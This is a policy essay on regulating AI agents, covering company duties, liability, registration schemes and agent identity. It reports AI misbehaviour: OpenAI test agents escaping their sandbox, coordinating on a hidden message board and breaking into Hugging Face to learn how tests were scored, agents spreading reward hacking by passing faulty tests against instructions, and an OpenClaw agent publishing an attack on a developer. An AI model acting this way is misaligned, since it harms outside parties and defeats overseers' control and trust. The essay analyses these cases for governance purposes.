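Supporters of regulating companies compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe account risky overnight. By contrast, they can approve drugs one at a time, because nothing a drug's maker does later normally makes a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. AI seems closer to banking, because a widely used system needs constant monitoring and a fault in one system can spread to the company's others. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) points out another reason to supervise developers: they often know more than their customers about a model's dangers, and can act before a dangerous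 capability spreads.

The paper describes a range of possible duties without endorsing a particular set. A light version would make companies disclose information about their riskiest activities. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble the regulation of nuclear power plants, with licences and continuous inspections. The duties could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as spies stealing a company's methods or an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

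In one of the paper's examples, which is especially relevant to agents, a company would regularly report whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, a new system or a change to an old one.

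Suppose a company above the threshold sells a purchasing agent and keeps all its customers' notes and skills on its own servers. In January the agents can do little more than pay invoices. By June some have collected detailed notes on suppliers' payment software, and the company's testers find that these agents can break into it. The model's weights haven't changed, so SB 53 wouldn't require a new report. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule, the company would have to disclose the discovery in its next regular report. If it decided to copy the notes to every customer's agent, it would have to disclose that too, without waiting for the next report.

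The reporting duty can cover agents' memory because it applies to everything the company runs. But the company only has to report what it finds, and it would find nothing if it never tested its agents with their accumulated notes. It would have to describe its tests, though, so a regulator could notice that this one was missing. Proper testing might involve reading customers' private notes, or at least running copies of their agents, and many customers would object.

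### Agents that no large company controls

The developer of the bakery's model would be covered, but it doesn't control the bakery's notes, tools or skills. The provider does, and it spends far less than $1 billion on research. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a response to a later post by Ball, criticises the debate for treating AI as a single thing to govern when it is a system with several layers. That criticism applies here too, because the developer, which knows the model best, may know less than anyone else involved about what one customer has added to it.

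A legislature could write lighter duties for companies that run agents on other firms' models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, suggests where to draw the line. It counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for example by letting it use tools, but not if it only deploys or integrates other firms' systems. A start-up with an unusually powerful harness might count as a developer, while an ordinary bookkeeping service probably wouldn't.

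Duties on companies seem less useful for controlling agents that individuals run at home. OpenClaw runs agents on a user's own computer with a model the user chooses. Its standard template includes an instruction for the agent to keep updating the file that describes who it is. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports on an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a software developer named Shambaugh. Shambaugh thinks the agent may have started as a harmless coding specialist and then, guided by its file, treated the rejection of its code as an attack on its identity. Whichever company trained the model didn't control that file, and it couldn't have cut off access if the user had downloaded the model's weights.

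Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be too narrow if, for instance, models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons. They don't have a very good answer to this. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would at least spend heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

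Supporters of registration have a better answer for agents that buy things. If every seller had to check an agent's registration, as Hadfield proposes, an unregistered agent on a home computer would have trouble buying anything, no matter who had trained its model. This wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, though, unless the website that hosted the attack had also checked the agent's registration.

### Software without intentions

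Much of the law depends on what somebody knew or intended. For example, the dealer who sold the bakery a dough mixer might have to prove that a buyer who invented a rival offer knew it was false. If software can't know or intend anything, a business might escape liability by having software make its false statements.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes preventing this escape from liability with objective standards, which judge conduct without asking what anyone knew or intended. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had taken reasonable care.

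The two law professors argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a person. A company that uses AI to do a trustee's work would have to meet the same high standard of care towards its clients as a human trustee. A principal couldn't escape a contract by saying they hadn't known what the agent was doing. Connecticut already recognises contracts between electronic agents even if no person has reviewed the terms.

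Some rules about intention exist to protect human freedom, such as the rule that makes it hard for American public figures to sue for defamation. Without it, people might be afraid to criticise the powerful. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this protection to programs, which have no political liberty.

Regulating companies and users would divide responsibility according to what each contributed. Suppose a chatbot invents a list of crimes committed by a real person. One company may have trained the original model, another may have fine-tuned it, and a third may offer it to the public. Each would have duties that fit its role. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for false accusations, install filters and keep updating the system as problems appeared. The user who asked for the list could also be liable for publishing it without checking.

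In the dough mixer case, a court wouldn't need to decide whether installing the negotiating skill had created a new agent. The change would matter only as evidence about whether somebody had been careless.

Ball had earlier put more of the responsibility on users. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, on the blog Hyperdimensional, he proposed treating agents as tools and holding users responsible for what their agents do, including crimes committed on the user's behalf. Users would not be responsible if an agent wildly exceeded its role, as set out in the user agreement, the company's hidden instructions and the user's own requests. In Ball's example, a user asks for a flight and the agent kidnaps an airline executive's son to get the tickets. Courts or arbitrators would handle disputes by adapting agency law case by case, because Ball doubts that anyone could design a complete set of rules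 in advance.

One objection is that agents may now have more intention than Ayres and Balkin assume. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies of their own. They would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, but would still attribute it to people and companies. So the case for human responsibility doesn't depend on software having no intentions. LawAI, a legal research institute, is concerned that if courts always translate what an AI did into something a person did, they may overlook important differences between AI and human conduct. It would prefer laws that address AI systems directly.

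### When several people are responsible, or nobody can pay

Dividing duties among companies is fair in principle but can be hard on the victim. The dealer might have to sue the bakery's owner, the provider, the model's developer and whoever wrote the negotiating skill, and each could blame the others. The developer might also say it couldn't have foreseen this skill, although *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a new or obscure cause shouldn't excuse the developer. The dealer would still need evidence of who had added what.

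Registration could make this easier by naming one party who must answer to outsiders. The dealer could sue that party, who would then have to recover the money from anyone else at fault. The registered party would usually know more than the dealer about how the agent acquired the skill.

Liability law is less useful when the responsible person has disappeared. Shruti Rajagopalan found that all five kinds of liability law fail in this case. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution published, she also argues that legal personhood wouldn't help, because an agent could be a legal person and still have no assets or human representative. Temples, companies and rivers have been legal persons, but they always had human officeholders whom a court could question or replace.

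Finding the owner isn't enough if the owner has no money. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) takes up Harari's question of what anyone could do to an agent with no money to lose and no body to imprison. One answer, as its title suggests, is to make sure such agents have capital. Another is to require proof of financial responsibility, as Rajagopalan would. Either would help a supplier with an unpaid bill more than the right to sue a bankrupt owner would. Arbel and colleagues argue that human liability is insufficient even when the owner can pay.

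### Checks that online commerce already makes

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about existing safeguards. Desai is a law professor and Riedl a computer scientist, both at Georgia Tech. They use agency law to identify problems to solve, then look for solutions in software.

| Problem | Usual remedy for a human agent | Remedy for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
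| Exceeding its authority | The agent may lose pay or become personally liable | Spending limits, alerts and reversed payments |
| Serving someone other than the principal | A duty of loyalty, with penalties for breaking it | Training for loyalty, which developers have yet to add |
| Hiding who the principal is | The agent becomes a party to the contract | Account and payment checks, and training to disclose that an AI agent is acting |

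An agent's authority is hard to define because instructions are rarely complete. If a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning, the assistant can reasonably choose a $150 courier over a $75 one. An AI agent has to fill the same kind of gaps in its instructions, but the threat of losing pay won't make it more careful.

Desai and Riedl rely instead on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. To buy a book, an agent sends a request to the shop's API with the customer's details, and the shop sends a request to the customer's bank. The shop or the bank can refuse. In their example, a historian asks an agent for a rare book without setting a maximum price. The sellers' pricing programs have reacted to each other and pushed the cheapest copy to $24 million, as two sellers' programs did on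 Amazon in 2011. The agent orders the book, but the bank declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit.

For smaller purchases, customers can ask their bank for an alert or dispute the payment afterwards. Shops can also turn away an agent that causes too many returns. These checks work the same way however much the agent's memory or skills have changed.

But a credit limit stops only large mistakes. It might well have allowed the $2,700 hotel booking that nobody wanted. Desai and Riedl themselves mention a *Washington Post* reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including delivery, without asking first. Payments are also among the easiest actions to reverse because a bank can refund them, whereas nobody can make readers forget a false accusation.

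Their second safeguard is value alignment, which means training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They consider it a strong barrier to misuse but admit that it does not address loyalty to users. Under OpenAI's published rules of February 2025, models were to follow the platform's instructions first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's. An agent might therefore pay $350 for a record player that costs $300 elsewhere because the business that built the agent earns a commission. A spending check would not detect this if the user had set a limit of $450. The harm could also go beyond money, since agents may ask for users' health information and messages, as Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out.

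Desai and Riedl would make loyalty one of the aims of training and have agents explain their plans before doing anything irreversible. Explaining plans is a good idea for expensive purchases, but people would save little time if they had to approve every explanation.

APIs are also less of a barrier to agents that control a computer directly. OpenClaw, for example, can type any command that its user could. Desai and Riedl reply that websites would still ask for a login or a payment, and that malicious users had started all the malicious behaviour found in a study of OpenClaw. That finding is reassuring about accidents, but not about malicious users. Shops can also sue. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose browser shopped on Amazon for users while concealing that an agent was doing it. A flour mill would find it harder than Amazon to detect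 such an agent or afford a lawsuit.

### Where the two sides agree

Most supporters of registration also want a person or company to pay for what an agent does. Desai and Riedl mainly fear that companies could use legal personhood for agents to avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried something similar when it told the tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The registers proposed by Hadfield and by Blycha and colleagues would make this excuse harder to use. Desai and Riedl would find the A-corp the hardest proposal to accept, because it limits the owner's liability.

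They also agree that people should be able to tell when they are dealing with an agent. Desai and Riedl want developers to build disclosure into training, and expect online services to demand more authentication to help trace harm. This is similar to the identifiers that Chan and his co-authors propose, except that each company would keep its own records. Private records may be enough for a shop and its customers, but they are less useful to an outsider like Shambaugh, who has no account with anyone involved.

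Regulating companies is also compatible with rules for agents' behaviour. Ramakrishnan co-wrote *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which makes the case for designing agents to obey human laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that regulating companies should be the only approach, and they leave room for some rules on uses.

A legislature could reasonably start with duties on large companies and use registration where plaintiffs have trouble finding someone who can pay. Registering a well-known company's agent would add little, since the company's customers already know whom to sue. Registration would add more when a stranger runs an agent on a home computer, although that stranger may be the least likely to register it.

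## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents to test its own models. Investigators now know who ran the agents and roughly what they did, so the case is a useful test of the proposals to regulate agents.

### Who ran the agents

According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests measured how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the models as agents in an environment that it meant to cut off from the internet, and switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. The tests included 898 tasks. There were 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Many agents given these unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some got out of the test environment and,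 between 11 and 13 July, got into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest count of the agents involved. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another. But about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of those agents took part in the intrusion, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

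Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on a version of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol that was set up for testing. No customer had used any of these agents.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them, and they warn that it made mistakes. OpenAI also chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details from their report. The counts are therefore approximate, although the investigators traced a sample of messages to check that few agents were missing.

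Hugging Face didn't know at first whose AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an AI-driven intrusion and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The two companies' evidence matched on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

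### How many agents?

The number of agents in the intrusion depends on what counts as one agent. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* refers to two agents, one for each model. METR counts each run separately, which gives about 700 intruders. OpenAI calls them an "automated agent collective", which could make them a single unit.

The agents' names don't settle what counts as one agent. Agents on the board chose their own names, often based on their task, and METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, took a similar name and asked for the first one's notes. It received them and then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. A law could treat the second agent as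 new, because it was a separate run, or as a continuation of the first, because it had the same task and notes.

On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, much as Ramil and colleagues propose. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had published keys, and there were 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not who ran that agent, because nobody outside the group had vouched for the keys. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

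It is also hard to say which agent a law should have addressed. PHASEONE10841 began by asking for help with its own task. Its successor sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, but wasn't one of the main coordinators of the intrusion. The agents that made the important advances into Hugging Face's systems posted them on the board, where hundreds of other agents adopted them.

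Stopping the coordinating agents might not have been enough. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR had identified as the most important coordinators. METR couldn't establish why. Activity fell sharply, but some agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out the next day. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it against OpenAI's own systems.

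In response, OpenAI stopped the whole test, shut down the family of research models and rebuilt the affected systems. None of these steps depended on deciding which agents were to blame.

### What each proposal would have added

An identifier would mainly have helped the investigators. METR could match names on the board to agents only because OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and an ID attached to every message would have made the matching easier. But the links that Chan and his co-authors propose between an agent and its subagents would have revealed little about the group, because OpenAI had launched these agents separately.

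Hugging Face would have gained less from IDs. An intruder has no reason to show one, and OpenAI would not have thought to put IDs on outside traffic because it believed such traffic was impossible. If OpenAI's systems had attached them anyway, Hugging Face might have identified the operator a week sooner.

A public register like Hadfield's wouldn't have stopped the agents, because they broke in without giving Hugging Face a chance to check the register. OpenAI probably wouldn't have registered agents it was only testing. Hugging Face also didn't need a register to find someone to sue, because OpenAI came forward. Warner's AI AGENT Act, with its register of providers, wouldn't have applied, because these agents had no users.

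Duties on the company fit the case much better. The reporting rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would have covered these agents, even though OpenAI was only testing them. OpenAI also had warnings to report. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July.

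A reporting rule might still have failed, because the people in charge of responding to incidents hadn't grasped the importance of the messages between agents and so wouldn't have known to report them. A report due every few months could also have arrived too late. A duty to stop a test when agents break out of their limits, and to keep it stopped until someone senior has reviewed the evidence, would probably have done more. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its most serious alerts. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law could require this of every large developer.

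A company-level law could also require a prompt public account. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's detailed report with the operator's short one. OpenAI later published much more and gave METR access, but it did so voluntarily.

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, often called the AI Kill Switch Act, would place another duty on companies. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would require large developers to be able to stop their models and cut off users, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. In July, though, OpenAI was slow to see that it needed to stop the tests, and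 it stopped them soon after it began to investigate the alert. A government that knew even less could hardly have ordered a shutdown earlier.

Identifying an agent's operator doesn't determine what the operator is liable for. The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but that the incident was likely to raise questions about liability and containment. Under the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend, a court could consider whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care without deciding what its agents intended, and the June warning would be important evidence.

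### The Gottheimer and Lawler bill

In September 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, responded to the incident with the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for organisations with agents running on their networks. The standards would apply to the agents, whatever models they used.

According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the standards would explain how to keep a continuous inventory of every agent on a network and verify who built and operates each one without simply trusting the vendor. They would also cover live monitoring, including for prompt injection and data theft, and withdrawing an agent's access at any time. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) adds that they would cover logs that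 nobody can secretly alter. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards.

Most organisations could ignore the standards, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. That requirement could also influence other businesses, because a company that sells agents to the government may not want to make a separate version for everyone else.

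The inventory would be a private register that the network's owner keeps. It would help a company whose employees had installed agents without telling anyone, which Gottheimer's office presents as a common problem. It would have been less useful in July. OpenAI already knew that it had launched the agents, and a list of 1,200 separate entries wouldn't have shown that they were working together. Hugging Face couldn't have listed the intruders until it had detected them.

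Monitoring is the more promising part. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning and actions would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the bill would bind OpenAI only as a federal contractor, and it is unclear whether the standards would cover a contractor's own research.

Gottheimer's office says he and Lawler introduced the bill on 9 September, six days after Axios first reported on it. Several security and internet companies, including Palo Alto Networks and GoDaddy, support it, but Axios noted that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress. Like Warner's bill, it will lapse unless the current Congress passes it.

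### Cheating that spreads

If agents behave differently in groups, checking them one at a time could miss dangerous behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this question with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

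In the first experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In a later experiment, Vaid gave agents a record of their teammates' work and varied how many accepted cheats it contained. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One agent in each network was a planted cheater. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the planted records, because the agents' own behaviour partly determined which agents had a cheating neighbour. Cheating didn't spread on the second problem that Vaid gave to networks, where only the planted cheaters broke the rule.

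The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so the weight-scope gap can include the effect of other agents' work. A register could describe each agent accurately and still give a poor idea of how the agents would behave together.

Catching the first cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Revoking one agent's registration might have a similarly limited effect if its work stayed where others could copy it. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with these warnings and 30% without them.

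Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Some agents cheated without seeing another agent do it. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. A careful test of a single agent could have found that weakness.

Vaid's total also depends on his counting an agent once for each round it worked in, so the 2,292 agents in the networks, excluding the planted ones, appear as 9,167.

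There is some evidence that cheating spreads between agents outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how a cheat spread among Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical problems, through a shared library of accepted proofs. The evidence from July is harder to interpret because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already trying to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever solved, so the agents faced a common problem before they began to coordinate.

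### Could a group be the unit?

Arbel and colleagues' idea of thick identity defines an agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals. This only partly supports treating the whole group as one agent, because the agents' goals overlapped but were not identical. METR found that some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test, to get information for the others. But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments withdrew from it minutes before finishing, because of the risk to its own task.

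A group is also hard to define, and this one's membership changed by the hour. A law would have to specify whether the group included the 500 or so agents that used the board but didn't attack Hugging Face, and the later ones that used what the group left behind.

A simpler rule would define the group by its operator and make a company responsible for all the agents it runs in the same environment. The company would have to test them together, as Vaid recommends, and monitor any place where they could exchange messages. This rule would have covered OpenAI's agents without anyone having to count them. It would also resemble the company-level duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

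This definition works less well when agents from many companies share a library of skills or code, because no single operator controls all the agents. Some duties could then fall on whoever runs the library. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. The library's operator could do both without knowing how many agents used it or who owned them.

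## What happens to a registration when the agent changes

The agents that broke into Hugging Face changed within hours as they read one another's messages. An ordinary business agent changes more slowly, but its registered description can also soon be out of date. The proposals differ in which changes they would reveal, which would require a new approval, and who would have to act.

### Four changes to one purchasing agent

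Suppose the bakery's owner buys a new purchasing agent and registers it. At first its memory is empty. It can compare prices and place orders, but the owner still pays the bills. Over the next 90 days it collects notes on suppliers, including which ones lower their prices when a buyer threatens to leave. The owner then connects it to a payment tool. In the sixth month the provider replaces the model inside it. Before Christmas the agent makes 20 copies of itself, so that 21 agents can negotiate at once.

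For each change, the table shows whether the scheme would reveal it to an authority or a counterparty, and whether anyone would have to grant a new approval or issue a new identifier. Three rows each need an assumption: that medical-style licensing also covered purchasing, that purchasing was a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, and that the provider was large enough for the reporting duty that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

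| Scheme | Memory grows for 90 days | Gains a payment tool | Model replaced | Makes 20 copies | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs with certificates | No / no | If a certificate lists tools / unclear | Yes / new ID | Yes / 20 new IDs | Provider and certificate issuer |
| Hadfield's register of agents | No / unclear | No / unclear | No / unclear | Unclear / unclear | Responsible party |
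| A-corp | No / no | If the public spending limit changes / no | No / no | Only through their tokens / no | AI manager |
| AI AGENT Act | No / no | No / no | No / no | No / no | Nobody, unless the FTC or a certifier requires notice |
| Estonian agent code | No / no | Yes / new mandate | No / no | No / unclear | Owner |
| Medical-style licence | Perhaps, through monitoring / no | Yes / new exam | Yes / new licence | No / no | Developer and licensing board |
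| EU AI Act | Perhaps / depends on the first assessment | Perhaps / probably | Perhaps / depends on the first assessment | No / no | Whoever made the change |
| Company reporting duty | If the company finds a major gain / report only | If the gain is major / report only | If the gain is major / report only | If the gain is major / report only | Company |

No scheme in the table would reliably reveal the growth in memory, even though notes and skills can make an agent much more capable. The payment tool is easier to notice because somebody has to give the agent access to an account before the tool can work, whereas the agent can write notes without anyone's permission.

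The order of the changes matters too. If the owner had connected the payment tool on the first day, a reviewer would have examined an agent with an empty memory, and the notes would have been added later without review. A review on day 91 could cover both the tool and the notes, but only if the reviewer examined the agent in its current state.

Ignoring a change in an agent's underlying model makes sense if the registration scheme mainly identifies who is responsible for the agent, but it makes less sense if counterparties also rely on the registry entry to judge how the agent will behave.

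### Is it still the same agent?

To decide whether an old registration still applies, an authority needs a way to tell whether the agent is still the same one. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks sailors replaced one by one. An agent might start on one Claude model and later receive new weights, new instructions and new conversations. Arbel and colleagues find no clear point at which it becomes a different agent.

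The easiest test to apply is whether the agent still runs on the same model. By this test, the bakery's agent stays the same when it gains 90 days of notes and a payment tool, but becomes a different agent after a routine model update. All agents built on the same model would also count as one agent.

Memory is closer to what most people mean when they say they are still using the same assistant. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, build on this idea. They define the lasting part of an agent at time *t* as

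P_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t)

where *I* is its recorded identity, *M* is its memory and unfinished work, and *B* is its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the computer are replaceable. An agent that moves to a new model is still the same agent if *I* and *B* stay the same and *M* continues from where it was. By this account, the bakery's agent remains the same after the first 90 days and after its model changes. The payment tool makes it a new version of the same agent.

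Zhao and Zhao tried this with an agent that already had a history. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then moved its conversations from Slack to Telegram. Its recorded identity, its memory and the IDs of 22 past tasks survived, but they don't claim it behaved the same way afterwards. A flour mill that trusted the old version would be dealing with an agent that remembered their past dealings but might bargain differently.

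The memory test fails when the agent copies itself, because all 21 agents then have the same past. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a rule about authority. Before an agent moves, its old copy stops work, and the new copy gets a higher authority number. Systems that check the number will reject the old copy if it starts again. Copies that go on to operate independently count as new agents. But the rule depends on cooperation, and a copy that still had a working password for the bakery's bank account could ignore the rule until the bank cancelled the password.

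A bank might prefer to treat whatever holds the right credential as the same agent. This is quick to check and makes revocation simple. But the owner could put completely different software behind the credential, and 21 copies could share it.

Whether the owner is the same is a more stable test of whether the agent is the same and, as in Ilves's design for Estonia, nobody has to count the copies. Without an owner to hold answerable, a court might have to do what a Brazilian court did in a paternity case that Arbel and colleagues mention. It ordered two identical twins to both pay child support because a DNA test couldn't determine which was the father and neither would admit it. The owner test fails if the owner of a bakery sells it along with its agent. Legally, the bakery would then have a new agent with a clean record, even though the agent's notes and habits hadn't changed.

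Otsuka and colleagues help explain why no single test works. They distinguish the identities of the model, the configured agent, the running process and the delegated authority. A model's identity can last until someone retrains it, while a process may last only seconds. A public body should therefore choose the test that suits its purpose. It needs to identify the owner to collect a debt and the credential to stop payments, but it has to examine the model, memory and tools together to know what the agent can do.

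### What Binding Agent ID binds

One way to prevent an out-of-date registration is to make the identifier stop working when the agent changes. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose something close to this, and their main example is an agent that buys a laptop. The identifier combines four items:

- a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's program
- a hash of its security profile, which contains the owner's identity, a mathematical template of the owner's face, and the agent's rules
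- an ID for the user
- a readable name

A blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter, stores the identifier. When the agent deals with a merchant, it produces a cryptographic proof that the owner's face matched the template, that the profile matches the public record, and that the registered program handled each exchange in the right order. The merchant can check the proof without seeing the owner's face or the program.

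This improves on an ordinary credential because the proof would fail if a thief stole the agent's key and used it with another program. But memory isn't one of the four items, so the bakery's agent could collect notes for 90 days without its ID changing. The proofs include a hash of the agent's state after each exchange, which makes the history hard to falsify, but a merchant can't tell from the hash what the notes contain or what they enable the agent to do.

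Adding the payment tool would change the ID if the owner built it into the program or listed it in the security profile. The ID might stay the same if the program could already make payments and the owner only gave it permission to do so, because the system keeps permissions in separate signed credentials.

Replacing the model might also leave the ID unchanged. The agent's program usually sends its questions to a model on another company's server. The proof shows that an answer came from OpenAI's server, for example, but not which weights produced it, so every check would still pass if OpenAI replaced the model. The 20 copies would also have the same program, profile, user and name as the original, and so the same ID, unless the owner gave them different names.

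When the owner changes the program, the public record stores the time of the change and the new version. Nobody has to approve the change, so this part of the system works more like a change log than a licence.

The proofs are also slow to produce. In tests on an Apple M1 computer, each one took between 15 and 40 seconds, although checking it took less than a tenth of a second. An agent that exchanged 100 messages with a supplier would need up to about an hour to prove them all. The system also scans the owner's face again before sensitive operations, which wouldn't suit an agent that pays bills overnight.

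Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter design that also binds the identity to the model. It puts a hash of the model's weights and software version into the identity record, so any change to the model invalidates the agent's identity. This would detect a secret replacement of the model, but a security fix would also invalidate the identity. If the hash covered memory too, an agent that saved five notes a day would need five new identities a day.

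### Declarations, logs and expiry dates

A register could instead require the provider or owner to declare the agent's model and tools, and to update the entry when they change. This works fairly well for changes that somebody decides to make. Zhao and Zhao already require a pause before an agent moves to a new model or computer. The old version stops and saves its work, and software checks the saved files before the new version starts. They also argue that an agent shouldn't automatically gain any new abilities its new server offers. A law could require notice to the registrar during this pause. An agent's memory grows without such a pause, because the agent saves its notes while it works.

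Declarations can also be false. In an example from Ramil and colleagues, regulators approve version 2.1 of a model while the agent secretly runs a test version of 3.0. Ramil and colleagues would look for such cases by comparing the declaration with the agent's measured behaviour over a period such as 30 days. If the declared maximum response time is 200 milliseconds and the agent takes 220, someone may have replaced the model. But the servers may also be busy, and response times reveal little about an agent's abilities.

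Logs could record changes to an agent's memory. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system for recording updates to models in which each record contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old record unnoticed. A similar log of the bakery agent's notes would let an investigator find out when it learned to threaten suppliers. The log would also contain much of the bakery's private business, and would help only if somebody read it. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, organisations were 82% confident that they could govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.

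The advantage of an expiry date is that nobody needs to detect a change. The sample authorisation in the paper by Ramil and colleagues lasts a calendar year, so the bakery's agent could go through all four changes before anyone looks at it again. A registration that lapsed after 90 days would be safer, but renewing it would achieve little if the owner only had to tick a box saying nothing had changed.

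If something goes wrong before the registration expires, the authority needs a fast way to tell banks and sellers. A protocol called CAEP could help. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it lets the issuer of a credential alert every subscribed service as soon as the issuer withdraws access. An authority that reopened a registration could use it to suspend the agent's payments during the review.

### Illustration: a million agents

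To illustrate the workload with invented figures, suppose a country has a million registered agents and each changes its memory five times a day. If officials reviewed one in 10,000 of those 5 million daily changes, they would have 500 reviews to do each day. At two hours per review, this would take 125 people working eight hours each.

A government could afford that, but the average agent would be reviewed only once every five and a half years. The bakery's agent would make 450 changes in its first 90 days, and the chance that anyone reviewed any of them would be about 4%. Random reviews could help officials estimate how common dangerous notes are, but would be unlikely to catch a particular one.

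Software could choose which changes to review. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless change in every 1,000, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day, ten times as many as the reviewers could handle.

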